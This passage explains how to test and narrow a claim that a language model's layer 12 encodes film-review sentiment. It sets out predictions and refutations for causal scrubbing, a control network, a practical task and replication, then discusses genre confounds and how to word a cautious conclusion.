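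| Causal scrubbing with reviews of the same sentiment | The score is high, and so are the results for individual reviews | The score is low, or a good average hides large errors | The swaps fail only on sarcastic reviews |
| The same procedure on a network with a known sentiment layer | It picks out the right layer | It picks out a wrong layer | It works only if a single layer does the whole job |
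| A practical task, such as finding angry customers' emails | Reading layer 12 beats counting words and simply asking the model | No result here refutes the claim, but a defeat removes a reason to care about it | It helps only with long emails |
| Replication by another team | The effect recurs with new reviews and new prompts | The effect disappears | It recurs in this model but not in others |

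Some of these results need further checks. If the opposite-sentiment swap has almost no effect, later layers may have compensated, so the researchers should also measure layer 12's direct contribution to the two logits. If causal scrubbing succeeds but nearly all the positive reviews are of comedies, the layer may represent the film's genre rather than the review's sentiment. The researchers would then need enough negative reviews of comedies and positive reviews of tragedies to distinguish sentiment from genre.

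Suppose both predictions come true, the scrubbing score is high except on sarcastic reviews, layers 9 to 15 have similar effects, and another team gets the same results in this model but not in a second one. The researchers could no longer say that layer 12 "stores" the information, because other layers are also involved and altering layer 12's contribution does not show that the information is kept there. They could instead write, "In this model, layer 12 is one of several layers whose contributions influence whether the model calls a film good or bad, in English reviews that are not sarcastic."
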